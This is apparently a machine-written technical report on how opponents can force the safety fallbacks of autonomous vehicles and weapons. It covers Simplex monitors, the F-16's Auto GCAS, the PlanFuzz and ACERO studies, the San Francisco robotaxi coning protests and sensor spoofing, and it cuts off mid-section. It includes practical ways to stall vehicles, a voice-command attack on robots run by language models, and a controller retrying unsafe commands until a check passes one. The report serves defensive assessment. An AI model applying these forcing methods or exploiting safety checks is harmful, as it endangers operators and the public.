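# How an opponent can exploit the safety fallbacks of autonomous weapons and vehicles

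## How runtime assurance hands control to a fallback

In runtime assurance, a small, verified mechanism monitors a larger, unverified controller and overrides it when safety is at stake. Engineers have built it into fighter aircraft, drones, cars and spacecraft, often under other names such as safety filtering or emergency braking. Interest has grown with machine learning, because a controller that learned its behaviour from data is very hard to prove safe in advance. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that methods for formally verifying neural networks still require a lot of computation and do not scale to the large networks in modern autonomous vehicles.

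Testing can't show that a large controller is safe enough either. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) notes that commercial aviation reserves the words "extremely improbable" for failures that occur about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody flies a new controller that long before putting it to use. With runtime assurance, the designer leaves the large controller unproven and instead proves a few properties of a small mechanism that can override it. The proof gets no harder as the controller grows, and designers don't have to repeat it when they update the controller's software.

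An opponent can try to exploit runtime assurance's authority to override the main controller. The behaviour that takes over (the fallback) is simple and therefore predictable, and it is usually less capable than what it replaces. A car that brakes to a halt, a drone that lands or a weapon that ends its engagement has stopped doing what its operator sent it to do. An opponent who can trigger the switch at will, called a forced fallback, gets this result without having to defeat the more capable controller. The problem arises in contested environments, where an opponent actively interferes with sensing, navigation, communication or movement.

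### The Simplex architecture

Most switching designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, credits to Danbing Seto and colleagues and to Lui Sha. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier, which would be the late 1990s. Sha's motto for it was "using simplicity to control complexity". Papers name the parts differently. In this report, the primary controller is the capable, unverified one (elsewhere "complex" or "advanced"), the fallback is the verified one (elsewhere "safety", "backup" or "baseline"), and the monitor estimates the vehicle's state and determines when to switch controllers.

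One control cycle, which might last a tenth of a second or less, runs like this:

1. The sensors deliver their readings, and the monitor forms an estimate of the vehicle's state: position, speed, attitude and whatever else matters for safety.
2. The primary controller computes a command from the same readings. The fallback computes its own command in parallel, so that one is always ready.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe after one more cycle under the primary controller.
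4. If it could, the switch passes the primary controller's command to the motors, brakes or control surfaces. If it could not, the switch passes the fallback's command instead.
5. While the fallback is in charge, the monitor tests a separate reverse condition, and returns control once that condition holds.

The primary controller can reach the actuators only through the switch, so the proof does not depend on its internals. The controller can be a neural network, a human pilot or a program full of bugs. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the monitor both execute correctly in every control cycle, and that the original design offers no protection if something like an operating system crash stops them. One remedy is to move them off the main computer, as Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) did in *S3A* by running them on a separate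 programmable chip and the primary controller on an ordinary processor.

Engineers disagree about how much to prove beforehand. The older approach is to verify the fallback in advance. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), a paper on drones, describes a safety controller that has limited performance but is simple enough to test exhaustively. The other approach lets the fallback be as opaque as the primary controller and checks its plans while the vehicle is running. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved such a design safe and used neural networks to keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe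 commands. A design that allows a more capable fallback may give an opponent less to gain.

### The safe set, the recoverable set and the trigger boundary

The monitor's test in step 3 rests on three regions, each inside the one before.

The safe set contains every state that satisfies the safety requirement. For a car driving at a wall, that is every state in which the car has not hit the wall. The recoverable set contains the states in the safe set from which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. It is in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set because it can no longer avoid a crash. (Their tutorial calls the safe set the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set".) The monitor hands over control at the trigger boundary, which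 lies inside the recoverable set.

The car can be worked through with numbers. Let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it, and suppose the vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, which would suit something heavy. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so the vehicle is recoverable as long as d is at least v²/2. It is convenient to write this as a function,

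h = 2d − v²,

which is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At 10 metres per second the edge lies 50 metres from the wall. A monitor that waited for the edge of the safe set would act at the moment of impact. Even one that acted at 49 metres would be too late, though the vehicle would still look perfectly fine and would have almost five seconds of driving left at that speed.

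The monitor has to act at more than 50 metres because it checks only once per cycle. Suppose it checks ten times a second. In one more cycle at full acceleration, the vehicle covers about 1 metre and reaches 10.1 metres per second, and from that speed it needs 51 metres to stop. So the primary controller can safely keep control only until about 52 metres, which is the trigger boundary for this speed.

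Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, state the general rule. They take the fastest rate at which h could fall under the worst available action, multiply it by the length of a cycle, and call the result λ. The forward switching condition, which hands control to the fallback, is then

h < λ.

Under this rule, the fallback takes over if one bad cycle could carry the vehicle out of the recoverable set. For the car, h falls fastest under full acceleration, at a rate of 4v, so λ is 4 and the rule gives 52 metres. The exact distance is about a centimetre more, because the rule uses the rate at the start of the cycle and the car speeds up during it. A real design would include a buffer to cover such errors.

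Two features of this construction matter when there is an opponent. First, the recoverable set depends on the fallback and shrinks if the fallback is weak. With half the braking power, the same vehicle at the same speed would need 100 metres to stop. Second, the margin λ depends on the worst that could happen in one cycle, including the behaviour of others. Mehmood and colleagues wrote their rule for flocks of friendly robots, where each robot allows for the worst action of its neighbours as well as its own. The same formula would apply to a hostile neighbour.

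For anything more complicated than a car and a wall, the recoverable set is hard to write down. Some designers compute it, or a cautious approximation of it, before the vehicle moves, so the monitor only looks up whether the current state is inside. Others have the monitor simulate the fallback in every cycle to check whether the vehicle, if it began its escape now, would stay safe until it reached a state where it could remain safe indefinitely. For a car or a multirotor drone, that state can be standing still in a harmless place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its designers use a circular holding pattern. Simulation works for systems with many state variables and for changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction gets more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs.

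Control engineers account for wind, model error and outside pushes by assuming that these disturbances are bounded. They write the disturbance as an unknown w from a set W and require the recoverable set to remain valid for every w in W. An opponent who can only push the vehicle in ways that W already contains therefore cannot invalidate the safety proof. But a larger W shrinks the recoverable set and makes the switch to the fallback happen earlier, so preparing for stronger pushes also makes the switch easier to trigger.

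### Filters that change the command only as far as needed

A Simplex switch is all or nothing. The alternative is a safety filter, which takes the primary controller's command and moves it only as far as safety demands. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, set the two side by side in a software library that offers both. The common form is the active set invariance filter. In every cycle it solves a small optimisation problem. With p for the primary controller's command and u for the command that actually goes to the vehicle:

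minimise ‖u − p‖² over all commands u that the vehicle can carry out,

subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here x is the state, h is a function like the one above that is positive inside the recoverable set, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u. α is zero at zero and increases with h. The first line keeps the result as close as possible to the original command. The second line, the barrier constraint, limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge of the set. h can fall quickly far inside the set, where α(h) is large, but cannot fall at all on the edge, where α(h) is zero, so the vehicle cannot cross. h is called a control barrier function if there is always a permitted command that satisfies the constraint.

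For the car, ḣ is −2v(1 + u). With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the constraint becomes u ≤ h/(2v) − 1. The table compares the filter with the switch for a car moving at 10 metres per second while its primary controller commands full acceleration. Each row is a separate snapshot at that speed.

| Distance to wall | Switching design | Safety filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 m | full acceleration | full acceleration |
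| 60 m | full acceleration | coasting |
| 55 m | full acceleration | half braking |
| 51 m | full braking | 90% braking |
| 50 m | full braking | full braking |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. Hobbs and colleagues also found this when they simulated both kinds on this problem. The filters were slightly more conservative because of the α term, which a designer can reshape to make them respond later and more abruptly.

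A filter needs a model of the vehicle with derivatives, and the command has to influence ḣ directly. If h had been the distance alone, the constraint would not have restricted the command, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues also advise keeping a fallback behind the filter in case the optimisation finds no solution. A filter makes the shift of control away from the primary controller more gradual but does not eliminate it. An opponent who cannot cause a complete handover may still be able to slow the vehicle down and, according to the table, can begin doing so from further away.

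### The F-16's ground collision system

The best-known runtime assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. As of June 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft (Castrejon, 2023, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*).

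The system is a Simplex design with the pilot as the primary controller. It predicts the path it would take if the escape began now, rather than what the pilot will do, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. This simulation tests whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable set. When the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, the system starts the escape.

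The F-16 always escapes the same way, by rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5g. A custom trajectory for each situation would sometimes work better, but engineers could verify a fixed manoeuvre beforehand, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it as what they would have done themselves. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres.

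The timing of the automatic recovery came from a 1995 experiment. Researchers had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured each recovery by "time available", where zero means a recovery that would just scrape the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

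The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose between two levels of protection, or turn the system off. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at too low a speed or too high an angle of attack, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. In a study during development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no ground to avoid, would probably make pilots turn the system off.

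If operators respond to unwanted activations by disabling the protection, an opponent who forces a fallback can do harm that outlasts the manoeuvre. An opponent can also exploit the list of exceptions. Standing down when a supporting subsystem fails is sensible if failures are accidental, but it lets an opponent who can cause the failure remove the protection. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues publish cover faults and awkward phases of flight, but none of them addresses someone causing these deliberately.

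Auto GCAS needs to fly the aircraft only briefly because a pilot is there to take over again. Castrejon describes a similar human backup on the X-62A, a test aircraft the Air Force uses to try out new autonomy software. The software may fly inside a "sandbox" smaller than the aircraft's true limits, and if it strays outside, a human takes the controls. An uncrewed vehicle that has lost its link to its operator has nobody to take over.

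### Safety without availability

The standard guarantee of a Simplex system can be put in one sentence. If the vehicle starts in the recoverable set, the fallback works as verified, and the monitor applies the forward switching condition to the true state, then the vehicle never leaves the safe set. This holds for any primary controller, including one that somebody has sabotaged. (It does not hold if the monitor works from false measurements.)

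The theorem's guarantee does not cover availability, the share of time in which the primary controller is in control. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies it. Hobbs and colleagues list keeping the command close to the primary controller's as an aim of any runtime assurance system, and suggest measuring how often the fallback activates, how much it changes the command, and how large the recoverable set is. These measures describe quality in normal use, and the theorem guarantees no minimum for any of them.

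Safety fallbacks can reduce availability even without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier design in which a verified lidar detector checks for obstacles that a self-driving car's learned perception system has missed. The detector can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop, so the car drives too cautiously even when the learned system is working well. In their improved design, the safety layer first sends the violated constraint back to the learned planner, which can compute a new command. The car uses that command if it passes the same verified check and stops otherwise. The safety proof still holds because every command must pass the check. Mehmood and colleagues address the same problem by changing the fallback. Theirs moves away from danger as fast as it can, so it needs a smaller safety margin and the primary controller can stay in charge longer.

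Security research on Simplex has mostly kept the priority on safety. Mohan and colleagues developed *S3A* in response to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged industrial motors by taking over their controllers. They assumed an attacker inside the primary controller, so their remedy was to switch away from it. They balanced an inverted pendulum (a rod standing on a moving cart), measured how long the control code normally took to run, and had the monitor switch to the fallback whenever the timing left a band about 0.6 microseconds wide. This caught inserted code much faster than watching the pendulum would have, and the pendulum stayed up. Switching this readily makes sense against that attacker, but each added trigger gives an attacker who would be content to see the fallback running another way to force the switch.

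Al-Eryani is the most pessimistic about what better monitoring can achieve. His recent preprint studies mobile phone networks in which a learned controller manages traffic and a verified controller serves as the fallback. He proves results about what a monitor can infer when an adversary corrupts some of its measurements, and constructs the best possible monitor under his assumptions. Even with that monitor, an adversary who can push the real state to the trigger boundary "owns the switch". The same reasoning applies to vehicles. If a vehicle really is at the boundary, switching is the right decision, and failing to switch would sacrifice safety. So no detector, however accurate, solves this version of the problem. The designer can only make the boundary harder to reach or the fallback less useful to the opponent.

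### Three routes open to an opponent

An opponent can create a real danger, for example by stepping in front of the car or flying a second drone close to the first. The sensors then report the danger correctly. Encryption and authentication don't help, because every message is genuine. Al-Eryani gives the example of handsets that accurately report bad radio conditions their owner caused on purpose.

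An opponent can instead interfere with the data the monitor receives, which is a channel attack. Two common techniques are jamming and spoofing. Jamming means transmitting noise strong enough that a receiver can no longer pick out the real signal, so that a satellite navigation unit loses its position or a drone loses its control link. Spoofing means transmitting a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real, so that the unit reports a wrong position without indicating an error. Jamming mostly removes information, and it triggers the fallback if the system is designed to treat missing data as a danger. Spoofing can make a safe state look dangerous, which reduces availability, or make a dangerous state look safe, so that the fallback doesn't engage when the vehicle needs it.

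Finally, an opponent can exploit the switching itself. If the primary controller regains control as soon as the danger clears and then heads straight for the boundary again, the system switches back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Hobbs and colleagues list excessive wear on actuators and interruptions to onboard components among its effects in ordinary operation. An opponent can cause chattering deliberately by creating a real danger or faking one, and may not need much effort to sustain it. When an obstacle lies between the vehicle and its goal, the primary controller steers back towards the trigger boundary each time it regains control.

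## Measuring how easily real conditions can force the fallback

An opponent can carry out a truthful attack by putting an obstacle in front of a vehicle, driving another vehicle too close or blocking a route. The monitor should respond to these conditions, so the designer has to find out how little an opponent must do to trigger the fallback, and then try to make the fallback harder to trigger.

Encryption and authentication protect the messages between a vehicle's components, but they can't establish how the obstacle got there. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can put a valid signature on its reading of a cardboard box. Extra sensors don't help either, because a camera and a radar that also detect the box give the monitor more evidence for stopping.

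Robots that listen to people have a similar problem. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how an attacker can play or speak short safety phrases, such as "stop immediately", to halt a robot run by a language model. Filtering out those phrases would defeat the attack, but the robot would also miss genuine warnings. This case falls between a truthful attack and a channel attack, because the microphone works properly but the speaker is lying. Checking who is speaking would help only if strangers never had a good reason to stop the robot.

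### What a safety margin gives the opponent

Take a car that brakes for obstacles. Its monitor might compute the trigger boundary as

trigger distance = v²/(2a) + v × delay + margin,

where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration, the delay is the time before the brakes act, and the margin is a fixed buffer. The table uses invented but plausible numbers, with a delay of 0.2 seconds throughout.

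| Situation | Braking distance | Distance covered during the delay | Margin | Trigger distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | 22.5 m | 3 m | 3 m | 28.5 m |
| The same, with position uncertain by 5 m | 22.5 m | 3 m | 8 m | 33.5 m |
| 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | 40 m | 4 m | 3 m | 47 m |
| 15 m/s, slippery road, braking at 2.5 m/s² | 45 m | 3 m | 3 m | 51 m |
| Standing still | 0 m | 0 m | 3 m | 3 m |

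The car brakes at once if an obstacle appears anywhere within the trigger distance. Allowing for the position error lengthens this distance by 18%, and driving at 20 metres per second instead of 15 lengthens it by 65%. Each term is included for a good reason but gives the opponent more places from which to force a stop. A longer trigger distance is also safer for an opponent who has to stand in the road.

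A designer has different ways to reduce each term. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop, and only slower driving or better brakes will shorten that distance. Better positioning would remove the 5 metres for position error, but an opponent who can degrade the positioning (a channel attack) can bring them back.

In the last row, the car is stationary but still has a 3 metre margin, or 8 metres with the position error. Under this rule, it won't set off while anything is inside that margin. If someone leaves an object there during a brief stop, the car stays stopped indefinitely unless the designer adds a rule that lets it creep past.

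Margins also extend sideways. A car 2 metres wide with half a metre of buffer on each side needs a clear strip 3 metres wide. With a metre on each side it needs 4 metres, which is wider than many lanes. The strip then includes the edge of the road, where people can leave objects without blocking anything.

### PlanFuzz and objects beside the road

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for this kind of flaw in self-driving software. They define a "semantic denial of service" as turning a normal driving decision into an overly conservative one, so that the car fails its mission or performs it much worse. The definition covers emergency stops, permanent stops, and giving up a turn or lane change that the route requires. Their attacker can't tamper with the car and may only add ordinary things to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars.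 They did not count blocking the road, because a car should stop in that case.

The hard part was getting a computer to recognise an unnecessary stop. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, does this with "planning invariants", each of which consists of a driving situation, a constraint on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that should continue as long as the constraint holds. For example, a car following its lane should keep driving if all the stationary objects are outside the lane boundaries. The researchers took the constraints from common driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook.

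PlanFuzz starts from a moment in a simulated drive and adds random objects. It moves any object that breaks the constraint to the nearest position that satisfies it, then runs the planner, the part of the software that decides whether to drive, stop or change lanes. It measures how close the planner's code came to choosing a stop, for instance by how much the free width exceeded the minimum, then keeps the closest scenes and varies them again. The planner receives the true size and position of every object, so sensing errors can't explain a stop, and PlanFuzz is in effect searching for truthful attacks.

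The researchers ran it on two open-source driving systems, the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and Autoware (version 1.14.0). They found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop.

The simplest vulnerability was the 0.4-metre buffer that Apollo 5.0 kept from every stationary obstacle, wherever the obstacle was. The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide, so objects just outside both edges leave 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres. Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treated an empty lane as blocked. Autoware had the same flaw with a buffer of 1.2 metres. At stop signs, Apollo lets vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier go first. Another vulnerability was that it counted bicycles parked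 beside the road among them and waited for them to leave.

In a full simulation, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres short of two roadside boxes and had not moved half an hour later. Wan and colleagues then drove a real car by hand along a marked lane with a cardboard box and a trash can beside it, and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware. It returned a decision to stop in every frame. Because Autoware wasn't driving the car, the test confirms that decision but doesn't show what the car would have done next.

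Eight of the nine vulnerabilities came from overly cautious settings or rules. The ninth was probably a programming bug, which a patch could fix. The other eight are harder to fix because the existing buffers may be keeping the car safe. Wan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making the buffers depend on speed, since a slow car needs less room, or detecting suspicious arrangements of objects.

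The faulty rules were in the planner, which would be part of the primary controller in a runtime assurance design, so the results apply to monitors only by analogy. The analogy is close because a verified monitor with a fixed buffer would stop for the same boxes. Engineers would probably need longer to correct the monitor, since they would have to repeat the safety proof.

### ACERO and hostile driving

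*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, by Song, Ozmen and colleagues, gives designers a reason to be careful about cutting their margins. It presents ACERO, a tool that looks for ways one car can make an automated car break a safety requirement, such as staying in its lane or reacting to a stopped vehicle. The attacking car must obey traffic signals, stay on its own side of the road and avoid crashing. ACERO tries many small changes of steering and speed in a simulator, rewinds the scene after each, and keeps the one that brings the automated car closest to a violation.

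The researchers ran 7,000 tests, covering seven safety requirements in two settings, and found 341 violations, or just under 5%. Of these, 219 involved openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and 122 involved Autoware. About 73% of the violations ended in a collision, usually with a third vehicle. The researchers sorted the violations into 28 distinct manoeuvres.

These are crashes and lane departures, so the counts don't measure how easily someone can force a stop. Most of them also aren't purely truthful attacks, because the victim's planner had correct information in only five of the 28 manoeuvres. In 13, the attacking car blocked the victim's view, and in ten, the victim could see but its software misread the scene. One of the five failures with correct information came from a braking setting that someone had left at zero.

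The result is useful here because both teams tested the same release of Autoware. It stopped for boxes that were not in its way. Yet in one of ACERO's scenes, after an attacking car moved erratically in front of Autoware, it drove into a stopped police car despite its large buffers. Reducing every buffer would make such crashes more likely, so a designer has to ask what each one protects against.

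Manoeuvres are also less dependable than objects such as a box beside the road, which needs no precise timing and keeps working until somebody moves it. When Song and colleagues added errors of up to 5% to the attacking car's commands, the sampled attacks worked only about a quarter of the time. Across 14 weather settings, they worked in 37% of cases against openpilot and 23% against Autoware.

Wan and colleagues confirmed that the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in 6.0, the latest version at the time. Neither study covers the newer versions of Apollo and Autoware released since then, so the counts are better evidence about a type of flaw than about cars on the road today. Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025) continued the ACERO work with a new search method in *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*. To their knowledge, developers were still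 not testing for malicious physical interference, such as someone placing a cone on a car's hood.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco

That example comes from real events in the summer of 2023, when an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the hoods of empty robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise. According to Fortune (2023), the group promoted a "Week of Cone" ahead of a hearing on whether to let both companies operate around the clock throughout the city. The group said in its video that anyone could do it.

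KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two people placing a cone on a car. The car's lights began flashing orange, and it stayed where it was. The group had done this dozens of times over a few months. KQED reports that a car stays frozen until someone removes the cone, while KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that it stays stuck until a technician resets it. The difference matters to a designer because a passer-by can free the car only if removing the cone is enough.

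Neither company told KQED why a cone disables its cars. The software may treat the cone as an obstacle, or the cone may block a sensor. In either case, the sensors are responding to something real. Unlike a box on the road, a cone on the hood moves with the car, so a stopped car can't get away from it by backing up.

The protests did not stop the expansion, which regulators approved that August. Authorities suspended Cruise's licence in October 2023 for a different reason, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). The protests show that people without technical knowledge can find a reliable way to trigger the fallback and teach it to others, but not that a fleet is easy to shut down. One group stopped a couple of cars in an evening, when the two companies had a few hundred on the streets.

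### How an opponent learns the boundary

The protesters needed only to watch, because a vehicle's visible reaction shows whether a given condition is enough to trigger the fallback. Suppose an observer knows only that a car starts braking for an obstacle at some distance between 0 and 64 metres. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time narrows the trigger distance to within a 1-metre range after six clean trials. Real trials are noisier, but the precision still improves quickly.

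An opponent with access to the software doesn't need to run trials on the street. Song and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which software the victim vehicle runs, rehearses in a simulator, and measures the victim's speed and position with the attacking car's own sensors. Anyone can rehearse against open-source systems. If the software is proprietary, an opponent could run trials in private on a captured drone or a stolen car, and the results would apply to every vehicle with the same software and settings.

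Published rules also help an opponent. If a regulation requires a vehicle to stop for a certain kind of object, the opponent knows what to put in front of it. The handbook norms in PlanFuzz and the federal safety standards that Song's team used to define their requirements are both public.

Varying the boundary at random to hide it can help the opponent. In the braking example, the monitor can't safely delay braking beyond 28.5 metres, so the variation can only make the car brake earlier, which gives the opponent a longer stretch of road in which to trigger the braking. It is safer to assume that the opponent already knows the boundary and to judge the system by what the opponent must do to reach it.

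### Estimating the cheapest forcing condition

An assessor can start by listing everything that activates the fallback, including timeouts and lost data as well as obstacles. For each trigger that real conditions can set off, the assessor looks for the smallest change to the scene that does so, preferring changes that are legal and look innocent. Repeating the test in different weather, and with small errors in timing and placement, shows how often the change works. The assessor also has to record how long the vehicle stays stopped and what it takes to get it moving again.

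These measurements can be combined into a rough figure. If an attempt costs c, works with probability p and stops the vehicle for T minutes on average, then each minute of stoppage costs the opponent

c / (p × T).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driving manoeuvre takes ten minutes of someone's time, works once in four attempts and stops the vehicle for one minute. Each minute of stoppage then takes 40 minutes of effort. An object that takes two minutes to place, always works and stops the vehicle for ten minutes takes only 0.2 minutes of effort per minute of stoppage, which is 200 times less. The condition on the list that takes the least effort per minute of stoppage shows how exposed the system is, and fixing any of the others first achieves little.

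Any measure of the opponent's effort has to include the time spent reaching the vehicle. Mission Local followed the San Francisco group on a night when it took up to 45 minutes to cone one Waymo and one Cruise. The activists said that company crews could arrive within ten minutes, so the group may have spent more time on each stop than the car lost. Placing the cone takes seconds, so nearly all the effort went into finding cars. An opponent doesn't have to search for a vehicle that follows a fixed route, and one who needs to stop a particular vehicle at a particular moment may not care if the effort takes longer than the delay it causes.

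Automatic search makes it practical to estimate how easily real conditions can force the fallback. Starting from scenes known to lead to a vulnerability, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find it, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. The search covers only the roads and traffic in its starting scenes, so it can't rule out an easier way to force the fallback. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the effort an opponent would need.

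### Reducing unnecessary fallbacks

A monitor with better information could avoid some forced stops. The car has to stop or find another way if an object really blocks its lane, but the monitor could let it pass an object beside the lane. Synergistic Simplex, a design by Bansal and colleagues, is meant to give the verified safety layer better information. It also lets that layer request a new command from the learned planner before stopping the car.

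The new design lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The earlier design, Perception Simplex, brakes for any obstacle it considers close enough, regardless of lane. The new one brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest.

The researchers compared the designs in a driving simulator. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle and ran each configuration ten times:

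| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned system alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed |
| Perception Simplex | no collisions, 0 routes completed | 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex | no collisions, 0 routes completed | 7 routes completed |

An opponent who uses roadside objects would find the new design harder to exploit. The objects would still slow the car, since its completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. An object in the lane stopped the car every time, but the simulation ended at the first full stop, so the car had no chance to drive around the object. A separate experiment with a different planner tested the request for a new command, and the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. No experiment combined the two features in one vehicle, and ten runs per configuration is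 a small sample.

The improvement depends on trusting lane detection, which nobody has verified. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified outputs, but Bansal and colleagues prove that lane detection is an acceptable exception if it is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function uses the other's output. If only the obstacle detector fails, the guarantee is unchanged.

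The result changes when both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to unsafe driving directly, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault that nothing catches, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. With both faults present, the probability of unsafe driving is

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the learned system alone,
- f₁ for Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex.

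If all three are 0.5, for illustration, these come to 75%, 50% and 62.5%. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, and a car that cannot detect its lane is in danger anyway.

That is reasonable for accidental faults, which seldom coincide, but less convincing when an opponent can try to cause both at once. The independence in the proof concerns only how data flows through the software, so one change to the scene, such as altered lane markings next to an obstacle, might still disturb both functions. The analysis also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and leaves adversarial road users as an open problem. Synergistic Simplex therefore makes roadside objects less useful for forcing a stop, but it gives an opponent a reason to attack the lane markings. If that attack succeeds, the car may fail to brake for a real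 obstacle.

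## Deciding which sensors the monitor can rely on

A channel attack can hide a real danger or create a false one, so the designer needs to know how many sensors an opponent would have to corrupt before the monitor could no longer distinguish danger from safety.

### Random errors and deliberate ones

Every sensor makes errors, and engineers normally handle them with statistics. Suppose a car's distance readings have a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A reading is then more than 3 metres too long only about once in 740 times, so a 3 metre margin covers nearly all such errors. Averaging ten independent readings reduces the typical error to about 0.3 metres. A designer can use figures like these to calculate a risk bound, which is an upper limit on the probability that the vehicle leaves the safe set.

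An opponent who controls the sensor can add 30 metres to a distance reading at the one moment when the error matters. The opponent can also introduce the same error into every reading, so that averaging doesn't reduce it. No error rate describes these errors, because the opponent decides when they happen. As far as Al-Eryani knows, all earlier guarantees for runtime assurance assume that the monitor's error is either zero or random at a measurable rate.

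Even with uncorrupted sensors, a risk bound can fail if something selects for the errors that let unsafe commands through. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026; not the PlanFuzz team) gives the example of a safety check that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe commands. If the errors are independent, a primary controller that keeps proposing unsafe commands until one passes has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten tries and a 92% chance within fifty. This can happen without anyone intending it. An opponent who writes the sensor data can cause such an error instead of waiting for one.

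### Several sensors for the same quantity

The car from earlier drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its trigger boundary is at about 52 metres. Three sensors measure the distance, and the opponent can corrupt one of them. Leaving noise aside, the two uncorrupted sensors always agree. If the readings are 70, 70 and 45 metres, the wall is 70 metres away and the monitor can ignore the third sensor. The opponent can therefore neither hide a danger nor force a fallback.

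If one of the sensors that reads 70 is removed, the monitor can detect that one of the remaining two is wrong, but not which. The car must brake now if the wall is 45 metres away, but braking is a needless fallback if it is 70 metres away. A monitor that uses the longer distance may miss a real danger. Averaging has the same flaw, because it gives 57.5 metres, which is still beyond the trigger boundary. Using the shorter distance avoids this flaw, but lets an opponent stop the car at any time by making one sensor report a short distance.

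In general, if an opponent has corrupted up to q sensors, q + 1 sensors are enough to detect that something is wrong, but finding the true value takes 2q + 1. With four sensors and two corrupted, the readings can split evenly, so the monitor can't tell which pair is correct.

Designers should count sensors as separate channels only if an opponent must corrupt them separately. Three satellite navigation receivers that would all accept the same counterfeit signal count as one channel.

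### Sparse observability

Few vehicles carry three of every sensor, but sensors of different kinds can check each other. A monitor can calculate speed from a series of positions, but it can't calculate position from speed alone, because speed doesn't reveal where the vehicle started. Control engineers call a system observable if the history of readings and commands determines its complete state.

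The standard model for this is linear:

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ,

yₖ = C xₖ + aₖ.

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the command, and yₖ is the list of readings. The matrix C has one row for each channel. The opponent can falsify up to q channels, and the falsification aₖ can take any value in those channels.

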